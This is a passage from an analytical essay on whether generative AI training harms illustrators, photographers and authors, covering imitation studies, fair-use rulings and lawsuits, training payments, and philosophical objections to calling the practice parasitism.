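Casper, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested imitation on a larger scale in *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists*. They chose 70 living artists who publish or sell work online and had more than 100 pictures each in the LAION data. They prompted Stable Diffusion for artwork by each artist, then used CLIP, a program that scores how well words match a picture, to label each image with one of the 70 names or one of three general labels such as "Digital Artwork". CLIP picked the artist named in the prompt 81% of the time.

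When the test was repeated with 70 random names, a stand-in for artists missing from the training data, CLIP was right for only 8.6%, compared with 81% for the real artists. This is close to a comparison of imitation with and without training. But Stable Diffusion itself uses CLIP to read prompts, so the two share many of the same associations between names and pictures. Some of the 81% could therefore come from details in the images that no art director would notice.

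A second test compared the generated pictures with real ones. For 63 of the 70 artists, a real work was significantly closer to Stable Diffusion's imitations of that artist than to its imitations of the others. But when the researchers paired artists and works at random, 16 of the 70 passed, although almost none should have. The test is probably too easy to pass because it treats ten imitations of one artist as ten separate pieces of evidence, when they may all look alike.

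Human judges have disagreed about how good the imitations are. Shan and colleagues asked more than a thousand artists to compare original work by 23 artists with generated imitations, and 77% called the imitations successful or very successful. Some could spot differences up close but doubted that the public would. Many respondents heard about the survey through professional groups worried about AI, which may have influenced their answers.

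The response was much less favourable in *The Art That Poses Back* (Dinu, Mihail and colleagues, 2026). Twelve artists from five European countries each supplied three works, and ChatGPT made two new pictures in the style of each. The artists rated the pictures 3.58 out of 10 for how recognisable their own style was and 4.83 for artistic value. The pictures closely matched the originals' colour and texture but not their composition, according to computer measurements.

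The mismatch in composition came partly from the instructions, which told ChatGPT to use a "different composition and concept". ChatGPT also had only one picture to work from each time, whereas someone fine-tuning a model might use 20 or more. Some of the originals were sculptures and installations, and artists are probably stricter about their own style than about a colleague's. Still, the artists reached much the same conclusion as Mengert.

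The experiment also suggests that removing an artist's work from the training data would not prevent every kind of imitation. A user can still upload one of her pictures and ask for more like it. Her work is then used without consent at the upload, and the generator's original training may have had little to do with her in particular.

*Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that scores how close a generated picture is to an artist's style and looks for the training pictures responsible. The program could help find the artists most at risk, but Dai and Gifford's experiment showed that a close match does not prove cause.

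### An experiment with novelists' work

Chakrabarty and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of training, though for text rather than images. They asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in passages of up to 450 words. Three AI models received the same instructions, with 20 sample passages by each author. The researchers then fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages the writers had imitated.

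Readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing which were AI-generated. The table shows how often they chose the AI's passage over the human writer's.

| Readers | Question | Instructions only | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Better written? | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
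| General readers | Better written? | 57% | 70% |

The "instructions only" figures are converted from the published odds ratios, which can make the difference in readers' choices look larger than it was. Each ratio is the odds that readers chose the AI divided by the odds that they chose the human. If 74% chose the AI, the odds were about 2.85 for the AI and 0.35 for the human, which gives a ratio of about 8.

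The two columns differ in the number of authors and in the models used, so it is fairest to compare results for the same author. Fine-tuning raised the AI's success rate by a median of 34 percentage points on style and 13 on quality. Authors with few books were about as easy to imitate as those with many. The median cost was $81 per author, compared with the $25,000 the human writers would charge for a 100,000-word manuscript, though the $81 does not cover the work of turning raw output into a book.

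These results show that training on one person's work can turn a poor imitation into one that most readers prefer to a skilled human's. They do not measure the full effect of training on the authors' books, because the original models had probably already trained on many of them. The readers also did not buy anything, and someone who prefers a 450-word imitation of Atwood in a blind test may still want a novel by Atwood. Illustrators' clients might accept imitations more readily, since many care more about how a picture looks than about who made it, but testing this would take a similar experiment with pictures.

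### Why targeted imitation makes the strongest individual case

A general model would draw teapots just as well without any one illustrator's pictures, so she can hardly show that she lost a client because the model was trained on her work. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on 32 of her drawings would not exist in that form without them, and it is easier to describe what would have happened without it. A client who wanted any pleasant illustration might still have used a general licensed model, but that model would not have offered her particular style unless someone supplied her pictures.

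Even people who do not object to scraping tend to accept this difference. In a 2024 opinion piece in The Art Newspaper, an artist argued that data-harvesting programs should scrape everything on the internet. The writer saw "a certain kind of vanity" in claims of lost pay from prompts that name no artist, but thought a picture was most likely to infringe copyright when its prompt refers to only one artist.

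An illustrator would still have to prove her loss, and the number of people who download a model of her style is a poor measure of it. Suppose 500 people download the model. Of these, 480 are curious fans who would never have hired anyone, 15 are clients who would otherwise have used an ordinary generator, and five would otherwise have paid her $600 each. She has lost $3,000 because of the model. To show this, she would need to find some of those five clients, or show that her commissions fell after the model's release while those of similar illustrators did not.

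This kind of claim also suits only some artists. Generators are best at imitating an artist by name when many of the artist's captioned pictures are online, and people usually fine-tune a model on an artist's work only if they want that particular artist's style. An illustrator who made anonymous pictures for small businesses may have lost far more work to generators yet have a much weaker individual claim, because no single model or prompt can be linked to her.

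### Market harm in American law

In the United States, companies that trained on copyrighted work without permission usually invoke fair use, which allows some copying without a licence. Courts weigh four factors, and the fourth is the effect on the potential market for the work or on its value. In its 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office accepted three kinds of harm under this factor. Buyers may take near-copies in place of the original, owners may lose licence fees for the training itself, and large numbers of generated works may dilute the market, lowering the value of human works without copying any one of them.

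The Office admitted that market dilution was "uncharted territory". In its hypothetical example, thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, and readers probably buy fewer of the human-written ones that the AI trained on. It added that imitating a creator's style can harm her market, although copyright does not protect style as such. Meta objected that the fourth factor does not cover competition from new works of the same type.

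The attribution problem arises in the romance example because thousands of novels from a licensed model would compete for the same readers, and no author could complain of unauthorised copying. To show that the copying caused the damage, an author would have to show that without it there would have been fewer competing novels, or that they would have appeared later or been of lower quality.

Lost licence fees are easier to attribute to training, because they result directly from the failure to pay. Evidence of a licensing market includes a press report, cited by the Office, that Shutterstock earned $104 million from AI licensing in 2023. *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (Gould, 2026) reports that Getty Images signed an agreement with OpenAI in June 2026, but the agreement covers the display of pictures, so it is weaker evidence of the price of training. Legal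 scholars quoted by the Office point out that the argument from lost fees is circular, since a licensing market can develop only if the law requires a licence. The Office concludes that unlicensed training is harder to justify where licences are available, but that there may be no market to harm where owners are too scattered for licensing to work.

The report may carry limited weight in court. The Copyright Office released it as a pre-publication version less than 24 hours before the government dismissed the Office's head, according to Manatt's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training*.

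Two federal judges in California took opposite views of dilution in the same week of June 2025, in cases about books. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training the company's language models was fair use. He compared the authors' fear of competing books to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many rival writers, and he concluded that copyright law does not protect authors from that kind of competition. On this reasoning, even perfect data on lost sales would not help the authors unless the model's output copied their text.

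In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the schoolchildren comparison, because one person using a language model can produce vastly more competing work than any class of pupils. He accepted that "indirect substitution is still substitution", but he ruled for Meta because the 13 authors had offered almost no evidence of dilution. Chakrabarty and colleagues draw four questions from his opinion:

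1. Can the AI produce books that compete with the authors' books, now or soon?
2. Which markets are the authors' books in, and do AI-generated books compete there?
3. How much does the competition reduce sales, and will the effect grow?
4. How would the threat differ between a world where developers may copy the books and one where they may not?

For stock pictures, Goldberg and Lam's study answers the first three questions reasonably well, but it lacks the comparison needed to answer the fourth. That answer also depends on whose work developers may not copy. If the ban covers only 13 authors, the two worlds are almost identical, but a ban on all unlicensed books could make a noticeable difference.

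Chhabria expected dilution to hurt emerging writers most and to spare famous ones with loyal readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues disagree because their fine-tuned models imitated famous authors so well. Both could be right, since cheap, competent work threatens emerging writers and targeted imitation threatens famous ones.

Anthropic settled with authors for $1.5 billion after Alsup found that fair use did not protect its collection of pirated books. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that a judge has given the deal final approval. The payment reflects the legal risk from piracy rather than lost sales, so it does not measure how many readers chose AI-generated books.

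### The lawsuits over image generators

Andersen v. Stability AI, the main case brought by visual artists, began in January 2023, and the court has not yet ruled on market harm. The defendants are Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and the AI company Runway. Opening reports from expert witnesses are due on 8 December 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). On 29 September 2027 the judge will hear arguments on whether the artists can sue as a group and whether he can decide any claims without a trial. He has not set a trial date.

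Such delays are hard on individual artists. *ARTificial* (2024), an essay in the Yale Law Journal, accepts that AI threatens creative workers' livelihoods but argues that copyright suits are too expensive, slow and unpredictable to help most of them. Even Mengert, whose case looks strong, did not own some of the drawings Kalu used.

Film studios have more money to spend on litigation, and their case against Midjourney may produce better evidence. In September 2026 a magistrate judge approved a procedure that requires Midjourney to copy all the pictures and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 of its model into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol*, 2026). Experts could then count how often a character or an artist's work appeared in each version's training data and check whether imitation improved as the count rose. The lawyers are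 not required to run this test for illustrators, and linking better imitation to lost work would still require sales figures.

The British case is even less likely to settle the question. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself, so the High Court never had to decide whether training on Getty's pictures had reduced photographers' sales. If Getty wins the appeal that Pinsent Masons discusses, it will be because the model counts as an infringing copy under UK law, which doesn't require proof that any client bought a generated picture instead of a photograph.

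## Checking what artists get back

Illustrators who lose commissions to image generators could still benefit overall if they gain enough from the generators in other ways. The relationship would then be mutualism, which Brown and Brooks hope to restore between people and their phones. Artists could gain by working faster, being paid for the use of their pictures in training, or finding clients who will pay more for human-made work.

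### Faster work

*Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it* (May, 2026) reports a survey of 1,033 creatives by Envato, which sells design assets and AI tools. Of those surveyed, 58% used AI every day, up from 49% a year earlier, but only about one in four reported any financial benefit. Envato belongs to Shutterstock, and the article is sponsored, so neither company had a reason to play down the benefits. The share who came out ahead may be even smaller, because someone could earn more by working faster and still lose more than that when clients leave. Illustrators may also gain less than other creatives, since hardly any of the established illustrators on Pixiv made most of their pictures with AI.

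In *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi online freelancers in mid-2025. Of the 11 in design and media, 10 used AI tools and 7 said AI was replacing freelance work. One graphic designer said a logo used to take him three to five days, and AI could now make one in 15 minutes at most. A former designer recalled an unwritten rule that nobody in his circle would draw a logo for less than $5. He said people now charged $1 to $3, and he blamed this first on inexperienced newcomers, then on template sites and AI.

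Competition can pass the gains from faster work on to clients. Suppose a designer charges $120 for a logo that takes her six hours, so she earns $20 an hour. A generator cuts the work to two hours, and at first she earns $60 an hour. Then a rival with the same generator offers to do the job for $90, which still earns him $45 an hour. She has to match him, someone else goes lower, and the price can fall to $40, which brings everyone back to $20 an hour. If she used to sell 25 logos a month and the lower price brings her 40 orders, her monthly income falls from $3,000 to $1,600, though she works 70 fewer hours and can fill them with other work if she can find it.

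She would need 75 orders a month to earn as much as before, so whether she earns more or less depends on how many more logos people buy when prices fall. On Mihuashi, customers bought so many more drawings that revenue rose even though prices fell by nearly half. A designer can also keep more of the gain if her clients want her in particular, because they won't switch to a cheaper rival.

Clients can get a lower price without using a generator. One of Hasan's interviewees, who does social media marketing, said clients offered her less and told her, "I can do this with AI, too." Hasan calls this pattern an "adoption bind", in which each freelancer takes up AI to keep pace while competitors and clients use the same tools to push down the price. The interviews don't show how common this is. Only three of the 30 interviewees described pressure on prices directly, and none said their own use of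 AI had lowered what they charged.

Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) gives a more optimistic picture, though Adobe sells AI tools to creative workers and benefits if they think AI is good for their careers. It reports that US job postings for creative professionals rose 8%, from about 10,500 in September 2025 to 11,300 in April 2026. But the first count came from the websites Indeed, Behance and Dribbble, and the second from the data company Revelio Labs, because Indeed had changed its policy. The switch alone could have produced a difference of 8%. Adobe acknowledges that a posting is not a hire, and the counts don't include pay.

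Adobe's interviews and surveys suggest that clients are claiming some of the time creatives save by setting shorter deadlines. Some creatives said clients now wanted pitches within days instead of weeks. Several had less social media work because clients were generating posts themselves.

### Payments for training

The best-documented payments come from stock libraries, which pay only people who upload work there. An illustrator gets none of this money for drawings that a developer scraped from her own website.

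Shutterstock sells collections of pictures to AI developers and gives contributors an average of 20% of the revenue, divided according to how much of each person's content the collections include. In 2023 the stock photographer Robert Kneschke asked 58 other photographers what they had received. The median was 0.69 cents per picture in their portfolios, according to PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023). At that rate, a photographer with the survey's median portfolio of 2,112 pictures would have received about $15 per payment. Shutterstock makes these payments about twice a year.

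Larger deals since then may not have raised these amounts much. Shutterstock (2026) reports that its Data, Distribution and Services business, which includes AI data deals, brought in $203.3 million in 2025. Even if all of that came from data licences, the contributors' 20% would be about $41 million, or less than seven cents for each of the 615 million pictures that Shutterstock held in 2023. The income is also uneven. Shutterstock (2026) reports that revenue from the same business fell 47% from a year earlier in the first quarter of 2026, to $21.0 million, and says the timing of deliveries can cause such swings. Revenue from its content business fell 12% in the same quarter, so data deals did not make up for weaker sales of pictures.

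Adobe paid its fourth annual Firefly bonus in September 2026 to people whose uploads it had considered for training its image generator. Adobe decides the amounts and doesn't publish them. RedShark News' *Adobe Stock at 10* (2025) found forum reports from contributors of about $400 for 10,000 photographs the year before, or four cents each. At that rate, an illustrator with 300 pictures would get $12. Adobe also let recipients of the 2026 bonus withdraw as little as $1 for three months, instead of the usual $25 minimum, presumably because some payments were very small.

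The bonus depends partly on how many licences a contributor's work sold during the year, so an artist whose sales collapse because buyers prefer generated pictures also gets a smaller bonus. Generated pictures count towards the bonus too, so some of the money can go to people who upload them in competition with illustrators. By April 2025 Adobe Stock had 313 million generated pictures, almost half of its collection, according to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025).

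### Buyers who want human-made work

Generators could also make human-made work more desirable by making generated pictures common. Artists gain from this only if it brings them clients or fees they would not have had without generators. An illustrator whose publisher keeps hiring her at the same fee has avoided a loss, but her income has not grown.

People often say they would pay extra for human-made work. *Struggle Premium* (2026) surveyed 70 students, and 72.9% said they would. Experiments on what people do with their money are less encouraging. Abel and Johnson had people read a story labelled as AI-written or human-written. Afterwards, almost 40% said they would have paid less for an AI version, but their behaviour in the experiment did not match. In *Creative destruction* (2026), an experimental market for games, buyers were willing to pay 6.8 cents more for AI-designed games than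 for human-designed ones when they did not know which was which. When the researchers told them, they were still willing to pay 6.0 cents more, so the label had no detectable effect.

Buyers of pictures may behave differently from buyers of games, but they would first have to recognise human work. In the test that *Beauty Is Human* analyses, the two pictures most often named as favourites were both AI-made. Even people with the lowest opinion of AI art chose AI-made favourites. Columbia Business School summarises experiments suggesting that artists may be able to keep their prices up if they clearly distinguish their work from generated pictures.

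Some businesses have practical reasons to hire people. An art director told Adobe that her team is not allowed to use AI to generate images of people in finished advertisements, and another said her company allowed AI in final work only if the models were trained ethically.

Human-made 3D models outsell AI-generated ones on CGTrader, a marketplace where designers sell models for games, films and architecture, according to *Buyers aren't yet opening their wallets* (Rogelberg, 2026). One in six uploaded models was AI-generated, but these made up only 2.6% of sales and about 1.1% of revenue in the year to May 2026, so they sold for less than half the average price. CGTrader's chief executive attributes this to the higher quality of human work, an advantage that may shrink as generators improve. Older human-made models may also have sold better because buyers had had more time to find them. The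 figures suggest that human designers kept most of their customers, but they don't show that designers gained any.

Illustration agents make the best case that artists have gained. AI Central's *The Market for Imperfection* describes agencies that prospered in 2025 and a revival of woodblock prints, linocuts and visible brushstrokes. But agents have reason to sound confident because they earn their living by promoting illustrators, and the article gives no income figures. It also describes illustrators with a competent but unremarkable style as under the most pressure.

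History suggests that a healthy market for handmade goods can come too late to help the many artisans who lost their work to factories. Newton and Dhole (2023) write in *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?* that factories had replaced most independent shoemakers by the 1850s, and that the global market for artisans' goods grew by more than 8% a year in the decade after 2002.

### What creative workers would accept

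In *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) asked 20 creative workers (seven artists or designers, six writers and seven programmers or engineers) what they would want in return for AI being trained on their work. All of them wanted to be paid. Many employees thought their salary was enough while they worked for a company, but wanted more if it kept using their work after they left.

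Almost all wanted to be asked first, and some thought permission given now should not last forever. One programmer did not mind training while the tools were weak, but would be much more reluctant if they could threaten his job. Kyi and colleagues recommend asking again as the technology advances, and warn that employees may not feel free to refuse.

Some interviewees wanted credit, while others thought their names were too little known for it to matter or feared being linked to whatever a model produced. A product designer said he would be furious if a far-right group used a model trained on his work.

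Payment might not satisfy people whose personal projects were used for training. The same designer didn't much mind models being trained on what he made at work, but he would never want anyone to profit from his personal projects, which he called "the stuff that I really care about". An illustrator who felt this way could have been wronged even if she received more than she had lost.

Existing schemes fall short of what these workers wanted. Shutterstock has let contributors opt out of future collections since January 2023, but this does not undo earlier sales. Adobe relies on its existing terms and offers no opt-out for work in its stock library. Kyi and colleagues found their interviewees mainly through personal contacts and the freelance site Fiverr. The interviewees' average age was under 29, so older artists with long-standing clients might want something different.

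### The break-even condition

An artist comes out ahead only if:

payments + added earnings > lost earnings

All three amounts must cover the same person and the same period. Suppose that in one year an illustrator receives 15 for the use of her pictures in training, earns 100 more by working faster and loses 400 in commissions. Her net result is 15 + 100 − 400 = −285. If nothing else changed, she would need a payment of 300, twenty times as large, to break even.

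Added earnings should be counted after subtracting the cost of getting them. If she spends 30 on a subscription to a generator, her loss rises to 315. Hasan also points out that freelancers learn new tools in unpaid time, which leaves fewer hours for paid work.

The returns and losses must also be measured against the same alternative. Her loss of 285 is relative to a year without generators. To find what training without consent cost her, we need her result in a world with only licensed models. Suppose she would have received the same 15 there, earned 80 more by working faster and lost 300 in commissions, for a result of −205. Training without consent then accounts for 80 of the 285. Counting the full 100 from faster work against the losses from training alone would be a mistake, because a licensed model would have brought her 80 of it anyway.

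One photographer's earnings show how hard the condition is to check. Brutally Honest Microstock (2026), the blog of a travel photographer in Lisbon, reports that his AI-related payments rose from $125 in 2023 to $804 in 2024 and $933 in 2025. He calls them "an early redundancy payment", and expects to sell about 48% fewer pictures in 2026 than the roughly 10,000 he sold in 2019, and to earn 8.8% less per sale.

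He doesn't give his average price, so suppose it was 50 cents in 2019. His picture sales would then have fallen from $5,000 to about $2,370 a year, and $933 would cover about 35% of the drop. The payments would leave him no worse off only if generators caused about a third of the drop or less. That is possible, because his sales were falling before generators arrived, and the worst damage at Shutterstock, once his best source of income, began in 2020. Some of the payments were for video, which the calculation leaves out.

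### Gains that go to other people

A charity that saves $400 by generating a picture for its leaflet may do more good with the money, but the illustrator it would have hired still loses $400. Economists sometimes count a change as an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do. By that standard, image generators could easily be an improvement, since many people get pictures they could not have afforded before. But whether a relationship is parasitic depends on what happens to the host, here the artists, so compensation they never receive cannot make it mutualistic.

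The same applies to gains among artists. If a printmaker's fees rise because handmade work is fashionable, that does not compensate an illustrator who has lost her clients. The illustrator may gain, like the rest of the public, when she buys something that generators have made cheaper. That gain counts, but it is unlikely to replace much of her income.

Developers or their customers could pass on some of their gains to artists. Kyi and colleagues mention "data dividends", which would share the profits of AI with the people whose work helped to build it, and suggest royalties set by professional associations or unions. The method of sharing matters as much as the total. Suppose a fund divides $1,000 between a photographer who contributed 45,000 pictures and an illustrator who contributed 500, in proportion to those numbers. The photographer gets $989 and the illustrator gets $11, even if she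 lost most of her clients and he lost none. A fund meant to repay losses would have to pay according to the income each artist lost, which requires income records that researchers still lack.

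## Weighing the objections to calling it parasitism

A developer could accept that illustrators have lost money to image generators and still reject the word "parasitism". People who learn to draw also study other people's pictures without asking, and many inventions have put skilled workers out of business. Some critics of the developers think the word is too narrow, because training without consent may wrong artists who have lost nothing.

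### Human artists also learn without asking

Illustrators learn partly from pictures that nobody gave them permission to study. Articles cited in *An Adapt-or-Die Type of Situation* (2023), a study of games industry workers, call borrowing from other artists' styles standard practice. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that training a model is no more "theft" than human learning is. The blogger giovanh argues that anyone allowed to look at a picture is allowed to learn from it, and that if learning required a licence, only large companies could afford to make art. *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI* (Perault, 2026) makes a similar case on behalf of Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that backs AI companies and so gains if they don't have to pay for data.

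The comparison with human students is a good answer to anyone who thinks learning without permission is enough to make someone a parasite, but a weaker answer to the net-cost test, which also requires that the learning leave artists worse off. Suppose a student spends four years studying an illustrator's published work and then takes three of her 40 commissions a year. He can draw only about 40 pictures a year, which limits how many more he can take. Other people learn from the pictures he posts, and he may teach or pass on jobs he has no time for. A few hours of fine-tuning, as in Hollie Mengert's case, can produce a generator that fills any number of orders in the same style.

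Generators differ from human students in more than scale, though. If 10,000 students learned from the illustrator and undercut her, she might lose as much as she would to a generator, but it would be strange to call them parasites on artists because they are artists themselves. Their earnings stay within the profession, and the next generation learns from their pictures. A developer's gains go mostly to the company and its customers.

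Human artists don't always give back either. *Towards A Diffractive Analysis of Prompt-Based Generative AI* (2024), based on interviews with young artists, notes that established artists may profit from the work of interns and lesser-known artists without crediting them. If a famous painter's assistants ended up poorer than they would otherwise have been, that would count against the painter under the same test.

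The philosopher Trystan Goetze gives a different reply in *AI Art is Theft* (2024), based on what artists expect when they share their work. They know that other people will learn from it, and most welcome this, but they had no such understanding with companies that collect pictures by the million. Goetze compares this to social media, where people share personal details to stay in touch with friends, not to help advertisers. Prindle Institute's *Who Should Own the Products of Generative AI?* likewise argues that people who posted work before they knew about generative AI could not have agreed to the training, even tacitly.

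That reply is strongest for older pictures, because an illustrator who posts a drawing in 2026 probably knows that a developer may collect it. But expecting something is different from agreeing to it, just as people who carry a wallet through a crowded station know it could be stolen but have not agreed to the theft.

Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, tries to distinguish human learners from AI models by their capacity for responsibility. A person who imitates another artist can be blamed for plagiarism, praised for doing something new with the material, or asked to explain the choice, whereas an AI model cannot be held responsible for anything. But neither can a camera, and we hold the photographer responsible instead. Bozenhard anticipates this reply and warns that responsibility for a model may be spread across too many people.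 That is plausible for general training, but when someone fine-tunes a model on one illustrator's drawings, it is obvious who is responsible.

Any rule based on these differences would have to restrict developers without restricting art students. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, a law journal article, proposes a new right that covers only AI training, because AI systems can process so much material. Bozenhard discusses James McIntyre's proposal to let website owners ban the software that collects pictures, much as galleries ban photography. The objection is that most artists don't own the sites where they show their work. Meta, for example, trains on public Instagram posts, and in many countries users have no practical way to refuse.

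### Losing to a competitor

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that the winner of a competition benefits from the losers' disappointment, but that the losers have no right to be spared it unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. On this view, an illustrator who loses clients to a generator is in the same position as a handloom weaver who lost his trade to the power loom. Painters faced similar competition from photography, which the poet Charles Baudelaire called "art's most mortal enemy" in 1859. Goetze notes that very few people now paint for a living.

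The usual reply is that the loom was not made from the weavers' cloth. Goetze quotes a digital artist who made the same point using bread as an analogy. Bakers may compete with each other, but they have to buy their wheat. In the artist's story, robots harvest a farmer's wheat without asking and deliver it to the bakers, who defend themselves by saying that bread is just bread.

Suppose an inventor buys cloth at a market, unpicks it to learn how the weavers made the pattern, and builds a loom that can copy it. His loom depends on the weavers' work and ruins them, but he doesn't seem to have wronged them by unpicking cloth he had paid for. Now suppose he instead took the cloth from their yards at night, studied it and returned it before morning. The weavers lose the same trade, but now they have a moral complaint against him for taking the cloth, not for learning from it.

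Pictures on the web fall between these two cases, because artists put them on public display but didn't sell them. The pro-copyright blog Copyhype points out that nobody questions whether developers should pay their engineers, chip makers and power companies, while only the people who supply the creative work have to argue for the right to negotiate. That is a fair argument for paying artists a fee or giving them the right to refuse.

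In the earlier invented example, illustrators lost 20 to image generators, and would have lost 16 of those to licensed models anyway. Mill's argument applies to the 16. It also applies to the other 4 unless training without consent counts as fraud, treachery or force. Treachery is the closest fit, for instance when a site invites artists to display their work and then enters it into training by default, as DeviantArt did. Scraping a stranger's open website is harder to classify. But Mill based his exceptions on the general interest, so artists could argue for another if scraping discouraged people from sharing pictures.

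Goetze also argues from fairness, using the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities are just only if they benefit the people who are worst off. Generators take income from artists, many of whom were already badly paid, and enrich large technology companies. Goetze thinks the injustice would continue even if developers paid royalties. That may be right, but the same argument applies to licensed models and to older machines such as looms. It is a complaint about how societies treat people whom machines replace, and it gives illustrators no better claim than weavers had. The argument also omits the benefit to customers with little money, who get pictures they could not have afforded before.

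Even if Mill is right that the losers have no right to complain, they have still lost. By the net-cost test, a relationship can therefore be parasitic even if nobody in it has done anything wrong.

### No single artist is needed

Silk (2025), in *The Merits (and Misgivings) of Gen-AI Art*, says that a single image has an "infinitesimal" effect on a model trained on whole libraries, and removing one artist's work would change the model very little. It is hard to say who the host is if the developer could do without any one artist.

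The host could be artists as a group. Suppose a bank clerk moves half a cent from each of ten million accounts into his own. No customer would notice, and he could skip any one of them, but he would take $50,000 in total, and he couldn't do it without customers. Similarly, the caterpillars of some blue butterflies live in ants' nests and trick the ants into feeding them. They don't need any particular ant, and biologists treat the colony as the host.

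However, illustrators don't share an income the way ants share food. One artist may lose clients to a generator trained partly on another artist's pictures. The group reply therefore answers the question of dependence but doesn't settle whom a developer should compensate.

It also raises the question of who belongs to the group, which must be defined the same way for both the dependence and the loss. If the host is everyone who ever put a picture online, developers certainly depend on it, but most of its members have lost nothing and some enjoy the cheap pictures, so the group as a whole could easily be better off. If the host is only people who earn a living from pictures, a net loss is more likely, but developers also rely heavily on people outside that group, many of whom draw for pleasure, like most of the illustrators on Pixiv.

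The charge of parasitism is strongest for narrower groups whose work the generators depend on and who lose customers to them. Stock photographers and illustrators are a good example, because developers have trained generators on stock libraries, where generated pictures compete with human-made ones. When a generator is fine-tuned on one artist's work, the artist whose work is used is also the one who could lose customers.

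A group whose members act together can also defend itself in ways that an individual can't. A sizeable minority of recent novels carry a notice forbidding AI training, according to *Don't train your model on my novel*. The notices probably have no legal force, but they show publishers and developers how many authors object.

### The word condemns before it describes

Calling a person or company a parasite is an insult, even though a louse does nothing wrong by feeding. A critic who uses the word can therefore show that artists lost money and leave readers believing that someone behaved badly, without arguing that anyone did.

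Calling people parasites has an ugly history. Nazi propaganda called Jews parasites, and Soviet law punished people without regular jobs for "parasitism". In 1964 a Leningrad court convicted the poet Joseph Brodsky under that law and sent him into internal exile. In an essay on artists' reactions to AI, Clarissou criticises comparing other people to "lazy parasites" as dehumanising.

One defence of the word "parasite" is that its social meaning came first. The ancient Greek *parasitos* was someone who ate at another person's table, and English writers used "parasite" for human hangers-on before biologists applied it to lice. Critics who use it of AI companies are therefore not misusing a scientific term. But the word still has two meanings, and readers can easily shift from the neutral biological one to the insulting social one.

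The alternatives to "parasitism" are loaded too. "Learning" makes the training sound innocent, and "theft" makes it sound like a crime. The University of Cape Town's *Generative AI* (2026) compares two other metaphors for generated pictures. "Remix" draws attention to how ideas are inherited, and "slop", a word for mass-produced AI content, to waste.

Readers can check how much the insult persuades them by replacing "parasitism" with the three conditions of the working test. Anyone who found the original accusation convincing but hesitates over the reworded one was probably responding to the insult.

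This objection is harder to answer than the others because defining the word carefully does little for people who see only a headline. "Parasitic relationship" is safer than "parasite" because it describes what happens between two parties and leaves open whether either deserves blame.

### Culture as remix

In the video essay *Everything is a Remix*, the filmmaker Kirby Ferguson argues that people create by copying, transforming and combining what already exists. Hip-hop producers built songs from pieces of other people's records, and rock bands reused one another's riffs. Silk cites the video game *Cuphead*, which imitates early Disney cartoons without infringing Disney's copyright. If all culture is derivative, it seems unfair to call generators parasitic for being derivative too.

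The University of Cape Town article contrasts Ferguson's view with that of the researcher Kate Crawford, who describes AI output as slop that lacks cultural nourishment. The article also suggests asking who is doing the remixing, because a DJ in the Bronx who loops a record has far less power than a company that collects the world's art. This difference in power is real, but it doesn't tell us whether anyone lost money, because a large company's remix could send new customers to the original artists and a DJ's could cost a musician sales.

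Ferguson's point shows that depending on earlier work is normal and so is no reason by itself to complain, but not that derivative work is harmless or should be free. Musicians who sample a recording now usually need permission and often pay for it, and hip-hop has continued. Goldberg and Lam found lost sales at a stock library, and those losses would be the same size whether we called the generated pictures remixes or originals.

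### Wrongs without lost income

Under the net-cost test, training on an artist's work is not parasitism if she has lost nothing by it, but she may still have a serious complaint. Most of the queer artists interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* earned no money from their art, but they objected to the training and worried about what it would do to artists who did earn money. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The forgotten moral rights in the age of AI* (2022) gives the hypothetical example of a photographer who opposes public surveillance and posts a picture of a friend on Facebook. Clearview AI scrapes the picture for its face recognition system, which police use to identify protesters. The photographer has lost no income, but her picture has been used for a purpose she strongly opposes.

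Many artists call the training theft. Bonner (2026), in *CHANGING THE CONVERSATION ON ART + AI*, reports that the artist Molly Crabapple called generative AI "the greatest art heist in history" on *60 Minutes*. She compared the theft of one or two paintings from a museum with the taking of billions of images. Bonner thinks the accusation deserves to be taken seriously, but replies that theft has a specific legal meaning.

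Goetze agrees that "heist" is false if taken literally, because nobody has lost an artwork. Plagiarism doesn't fit the general case either, since generators rarely reproduce a training picture, and not everyone who uses one is imitating a particular artist. Goetze settles on theft of labour, and builds the argument from the 17th-century philosopher John Locke:

1. People own themselves, so they own their labour.
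2. When an artist works on materials that are free to all, such as ideas, stories and techniques, she mixes her labour with them and owns the result.
3. Someone who takes the result without permission has no right to what they make from it, even if they add labour of their own. A thief who bakes a cake from a farmer's stolen grain doesn't own the cake.
4. Developers took artists' pictures without permission, so they had no right to build generators from them.

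An obvious objection is that training doesn't take anything from the artist, who keeps her picture, while the farmer loses his grain. Goetze answers that theft doesn't have to deprive anyone of anything. On this account, every kind of theft involves using something that belongs to another person without her consent, and it is wrong because it treats her as a mere means to somebody else's ends.

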